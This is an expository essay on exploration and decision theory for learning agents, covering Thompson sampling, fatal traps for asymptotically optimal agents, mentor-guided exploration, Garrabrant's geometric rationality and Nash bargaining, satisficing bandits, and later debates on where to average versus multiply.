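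So whether exploring was a good idea depends on how much harm the wolves do. Suppose the 90% is well calibrated, so there are wolves in nine cases out of ten. If the agent loses only a day's reward to them, Thompson sampling earns a long-run average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 a day, which beats the 0.5 from always taking *b*. If the wolves are fatal, that average is 0.1.

The 2016 convergence theorem still holds for the dead agent. It compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, and after the wolves have eaten it, every action is equally good. Leike and colleagues therefore advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

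Cohen and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem in their 2020 paper. They consider an agent that reaches the best value with probability 1 in every computable environment, and they assume that its true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum possible. Then, for any given event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a real-world agent that can't reach anything dangerous has lost most of its ordinary abilities.

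For any plan, the proof uses an environment that matches the true one until the agent has carried out the plan one more time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out, and it would miss that reward if it never tried the plan again. So it has to try every plan infinitely often. If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives *n* separate attempts with probability at most 0.99^*n*, which goes to zero as *n* grows.

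A slightly weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that the Thompson sampling agent tries everything even without the no-heaven assumption. Given this, they find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. One of them recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

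Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They prove that, with a bounded horizon, the chance of handing over control goes to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than Thompson sampling, Inq and its own mentor, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps.

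This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it depends on having a mentor who avoids the dangers. Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

Garrabrant's model allows traps, because the environment may react to everything the agent has done. But the fixed margin in his proof sketch does exclude fatal traps, because no action can beat another by that margin once every action gives zero reward. His agent also considers only the current day's reward. If an action gives the most reward today but ruins every later day, it still ranks first under every hypothesis that describes this correctly, so the agent takes it even when it is certain of the trap.

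Later in the sequence, Garrabrant concedes that an agent should stop exploring and do what looks best if it has no time left to learn, or if it faces a single event that will largely determine how good the future is. With the harmless wolves, trying *a* lowers expected reward by 0.4 that day and raises it by 0.05 on each later day, so it is worthwhile only if more than eight days follow. Thompson sampling ignores how many days remain, so the agent still tries *a* with probability 0.1 on its last day.

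## Where to average and where to multiply: the debate from 2022 to 2026

Thompson sampling averages within each hypothesis and multiplies across hypotheses. At the end of *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant turns this into a general pattern, with a line he calls the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means:

G across clusters, E within each cluster

A cluster is a group whose members' values the agent adds together. The outer product then treats the whole cluster as one unit.

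### The second sense of "exploit"

Garrabrant says the parts within a cluster may exploit each other, by which he means that the agent maximizes their total without regard to who gets it. Multiplying across clusters rules this out between clusters, because the product is zero if any cluster gets nothing.

Nash bargaining has the same structure, with people as the clusters. The bargainers average over what might happen to each person and multiply across persons. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake, and the whole cake is worth 100 units of utility to Ann but only 1 to Ben. Maximizing the sum gives Ann all of it. If Ann gets a share *s*, the product is 100*s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half. The 100 makes no difference, so there is no need to compare Ann's units with Ben's. Philosophers call someone like Ann, who gets everything when the sum is maximized, a utility monster. Garrabrant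 sees the same failure in the expected-reward rule, which puts all the hypotheses into one cluster.

Clusters can also be too small. If every unit of reward is its own cluster, the agent maximizes Σ *r*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where *r*(*a*) is the average reward for action *a*. By the same algebra that led to probability matching, it then takes each action in proportion to its average reward. With the average rewards of 3, 5.3 and 1.2 from the three-hypothesis example, it takes x, y and z about 32%, 56% and 13% of the time. Learning more doesn't make it settle on the best action. If it were certain of hypothesis 1, where the rewards are 6, 5 and 0, it would still take y five times out of eleven.

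Between these extremes, the answer still depends on where averaging stops and multiplying begins. In *Respecting Your Local Preferences*, another post in the sequence, Garrabrant imagines an agent two-thirds of which wants to save the world and one-third of which wants to play a video game. Suppose it will face one of five equally likely situations, in which a day's work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good, and it decides in advance how to split its time in each. If the wish to play is a single party to the bargain, the agent always plays in the two situations where work does the least good and works in the other three. If the wish to play in each situation is a separate party, with a fifteenth of the weight, the agent plays 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% of the time, in order of how much good work does. The average good done is 2.4 units a day with a single party and 2 with separate parties.

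Garrabrant gives no rule for where to average and where to multiply. He endorses exploitation among his own subagents in some places and not in others, and says the same of his family, country and species. He says we might want a large "circle of exploitation" eventually but a small one while we are still exploring.

### The six-digit lock

A commenter on the post complained that Thompson sampling is too perfectionistic, because it picks an action that is optimal in some world over one that is very good in all of them. His example is a suitcase with a six-digit lock. Each turn, the agent can guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or pass for a reward of 9. Each of the million combinations is a hypothesis.

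A guess is worth 1 + 9/1,000,000, or about 1.00001, on average. But a Thompson sampling agent never passes, because under each hypothesis the best action is to enter that hypothesis's combination. With one turn a day, it needs about 500,000 days on average to open the lock, and on nearly all of them it earns 8 less than it would by passing. It then earns 1 a day more than an agent that always passes, and catches up with that agent about 11,000 years later.

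The commenter anticipated the reply that guessing at least teaches the agent something, so he added a version in which the agent also guesses when it passes and finds out whether it was right, but gets 9 either way. Guessing for the reward then teaches the agent no more than passing does, but Thompson sampling still guesses for the reward.

The problem comes from the inner argmax, which keeps only the best action under each hypothesis and discards the fact that passing is a close second. Multiplication isn't the cause, because the plurality rule has the same problem. If the agent treats the combination as chance within one hypothesis, passing is the best action under that hypothesis, and the agent passes until it knows the combination.

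Garrabrant noted in his reply that the agent could drop the argmax, keep the product and let the hypotheses bargain directly over rewards. This works well on the lock, since passing gives a reward of 9 under every hypothesis.

He pointed out that direct bargaining has the drawback of depending on the zero point, the outcome that counts as zero gain. In the three-hypothesis example, the agent always takes y if zero gain is set at zero reward. If the zero point under hypothesis 1 is instead 4.5, its rewards of 6 and 5 count as gains of 1.5 and 0.5, and the best bargain has the agent take x a quarter of the time, although no reward has changed. Thompson sampling has what Garrabrant calls a "semi-principled" zero, because the argmax turns rewards into probabilities, and zero means never taking the action that a hypothesis ranks first. He also defended the rule by its long-run guarantees.

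### Settling for good enough

Those guarantees give little information about how long the agent has to wait. In the 2016 paper where they proved one of them, Leike and colleagues also described a bandit much like the lock. It has *n* + 1 arms. The first always pays 1 − *ε*, for a small *ε*. One of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1. Thompson sampling never tries the first arm, and goes through *n*/2 of the others on average before it finds the best one.

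If *n* is 1,000 and *ε* is 0.005, Thompson sampling loses about 500 in total, while an agent that always pulls the safe arm loses 5 over the first thousand pulls. Thompson sampling has the smaller total loss only after about 100,000 pulls. An optimal planner with a discount factor of 0.99 would never start exploring.

Leike and colleagues also note that the agent can include the average of all its hypotheses as another hypothesis. On the lock, this is the hypothesis that the combination is random. It makes the same predictions as the agent's overall beliefs, so evidence never changes its share of the posterior. If the agent gives this hypothesis a 99% share, the agent passes on 99% of turns and guesses on the other 1% until it finds the combination. So the choice between averaging and sampling can be a matter of degree, though someone still has to choose the share.

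In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) propose a "satisficing" version of Thompson sampling. It draws a hypothesis as usual but then takes an action that is good enough under that hypothesis, instead of seeking the best one. The designer decides what counts as good enough.

Their simplest example has a huge number of arms, each with a fixed payout somewhere between 0 and 1, all values equally likely. One pull reveals an arm's payout. Ordinary Thompson sampling tries a new arm almost every time, because some untried arm is almost certainly better than the best one so far. With infinitely many arms it never repeats one, so its average payout stays at 0.5. The satisficing agent stops at the first arm that pays at least 1 − *ε*, which takes about 1/*ε* pulls however many arms there are.

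The right tolerance depends on the agent's patience. A search of 1/*ε* tries costs about half a unit per try, and settling costs about *ε*/2 on every later pull. With a discount factor *α*, the total is roughly

1/(2*ε*) + *ε*/(2(1 − *α*))

This is smallest at *ε* = √(1 − *α*), where it equals 1/√(1 − *α*), the bound that Russo and Van Roy prove. Ordinary Thompson sampling loses 1/(2(1 − *α*)). When *α* is 0.99, the satisficing agent accepts the first arm above 0.9 and loses at most 10, while Thompson sampling loses 50. When *α* is 0.9999, the satisficing agent loses at most 100, while Thompson sampling loses 5,000.

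Russo and Van Roy attribute the difference to how much the agent has to learn. Identifying the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first arm above 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits. On the lock, an agent that accepts anything within 1 of the best reward has nothing to learn, because passing qualifies under every hypothesis.

Satisficing addresses the complaint about perfectionism but loses part of what Garrabrant wanted. The agent may never find the best action, and its choices again depend on the size of the rewards, because its tolerance is measured in units of reward.

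### Which things can be added?

Another reader thought that where to draw the boundary was perhaps the key question, and proposed commensurability as the test. She suggested adding values within a group whose members have a common currency and are willing to sacrifice for each other, and multiplying between groups that don't have this relationship. She counted people as one group if they accept changes in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if nobody pays the compensation. Someone else had come to the comments to suggest the same thing.

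The first reader also questioned her own proposal, because she found it odd to treat different views about the world as incommensurable, particularly when one person holds them all. The second reader was more comfortable with this, and compared such views to islands, each a different way of making sense of the world, with no simple path between them.

This doubt is serious for Garrabrant's toy model. The agent knows its reward function, which is the same under every hypothesis, so a reward of 5 means the same thing whichever hypothesis is true. If commensurable things belong in one cluster, then all the hypotheses belong in one cluster, and the result is the expected-reward rule. The proposal fits bargaining between people much better than it fits Thompson sampling.

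### Alice and Bob

Thompson sampling also conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. One of these axioms is independence: an agent that likes B at least as much as A should also like "C with probability *p*, otherwise B" at least as much as "C with probability *p*, otherwise A".

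A strict preference for randomizing violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent likes x at least as much as y, but strictly prefers a fair coin flip between them to either one. By independence, the ranking must stay the same if we replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of x. This turns y into the coin flip and leaves x unchanged, so x must be at least as good as the coin flip.

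Garrabrant accepts the conflict and rejects independence. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like moving there far more than living in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to take the job if he gets it. Because this already gives Bob so much, they also agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

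Suppose their utilities, measured from the zero point, are:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, Boston has a product of 8 and Atlanta has a product of 3. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Boston gives Alice 2 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 17.6. Falling back on Atlanta gives them 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of 18.04. So adding the same chance of California to both options switches the couple's choice from Boston to Atlanta.

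The usual objection to such preferences is that they allow a Dutch book, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money for certain. Suppose the couple picks the Atlanta plan, and then Bob doesn't get the job. A bookie offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities from scratch, they pay the penny, though they could have had the Boston plan for free.

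Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay. They are updateless, meaning they follow the policy that was best before they learned about the job. Bob did well in the possible worlds where he got the offer, and the couple still counts those worlds after learning that they aren't in one. A Thompson sampling agent needs a similar commitment on a small scale. It has to act on the hypothesis it draws, even though taking one action for certain scores zero under the rule that led it to randomize.

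Commenters raised several objections. One argued that the couple could keep the independence axiom if their utility function took into account whether Bob got the offer, so that "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" were different outcomes. This works, but it makes the axiom very hard to violate, since a finer description of the outcomes can explain almost any reversal.

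Another commenter proposed a form of insurance in which Bob would compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off than under the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum and make a side payment. He had deliberately chosen a decision so large that compensation might not be possible. In effect, he accepted the commensurability test for people, since a couple who can fully compensate each other should behave as one cluster.

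The same commenter cited a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If each person and the group satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The commenter concluded that Nash bargaining may be a useful way to make decisions but shouldn't be called a group's preferences. But the theorem can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the group obeys the independence axiom, and Garrabrant denies that assumption.

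In the last post of the sequence, Garrabrant admitted that he didn't have the mathematics for a complete framework. He described what he had as "a reaction to a flawed theory" and a suggestion of where a better one might develop. He said that several of the posts had been propaganda that passed over the flaws, and gave the example of where the zero points come from.

### Later attempts

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski takes the zero point from what the agent would do without a bargain. He starts from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent never updates but chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior. Demski worries about what this would mean for an AI that has to learn what people value.

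Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will soon find out which. Filling the world with the right thing is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. Following the evidence has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. Now suppose that whichever thing people value, they value it just as much in the counterfactual world where the AI finds out the opposite. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so an updateless AI would make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

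Demski's remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an agent that does update, perhaps one that uses Thompson sampling. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. If the fallback in this example is to follow the evidence, no policy can do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback and makes puppies when people value puppies.

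A commenter objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, making only rainbows is right, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this is right if the even odds describe what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about people's true values, he argued, making only rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. The disagreement is again about whether to average over hypotheses.

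Demski calls the connection to Garrabrant's work "a bit weak". Demski's bargain always ends in a policy that can't be improved for one hypothesis without making another worse off. Such a policy also maximizes expected utility under some adjusted prior, so his agent satisfies the axioms that Garrabrant rejects. The method also stalls if two hypotheses are exactly opposed. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither can gain under an acceptable policy. The product of the gains is then zero for every acceptable policy, and the AI has no reason to make improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

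*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by MorgneticField, derives Thompson sampling from a bargain among arms rather than among hypotheses. Each arm has an advocate who wants only for the agent to pull that arm, and whose voting weight is the probability that the arm is best. If the advocates fail to agree, each gets zero. This bargain produces probability matching, but MorgneticField lists as an open question why the advocates should want influence rather than reward.

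The post also finds that bargaining between groups doesn't reproduce bargaining among all their members. Let *S* and *T* be the products that two groups maximize internally, and *s* and *t* the values of those products if the groups don't cooperate. When the groups bargain, they maximize

(*S* − *s*)(*T* − *t*) = *ST* − *tS* − *sT* + *st*

If all the members bargained together from their individual fallbacks, they would maximize *ST* alone. Suppose one plan gives *S* = 10 and *T* = 10, and another gives *S* = 20 and *T* = 6. The members together would choose the second, by 120 to 100, but if *s* and *t* are both 5, the groups would choose the first, by 25 to 15. The choice of plan can therefore depend on whether the members bargain individually or as groups, even when everyone maximizes a product.

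MorgneticField would prefer a theory with no arithmetic clusters, built from simple parts that each count one thing, such as dollars or bananas. But if an agent had ten such parts and could pursue only one at a time, it might just divide its effort equally among them. Garrabrant warned that agents fail this way when their clusters are too small.

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and political theory, applied the question of where to average and where to multiply to politics in a March 2026 essay on how economic efficiency can undermine autonomy. His example is a land value tax, which falls equally on a community hub and on a business that could use the same plot. Economists consider it efficient when the tax pushes the land toward the more productive use. Ngo objects that society also needs groups that can resist such pressure, partly because they try out ways of living that a market wouldn't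 support.

He suspects that arithmetic rationality is closely related to economic thinking, and geometric rationality to this concern for autonomy. He thinks agents become internally dysfunctional when they take maximizing efficiency too far, so geometric rationality has to govern it. He leaves open how to draw a principled boundary between the two kinds of rationality.
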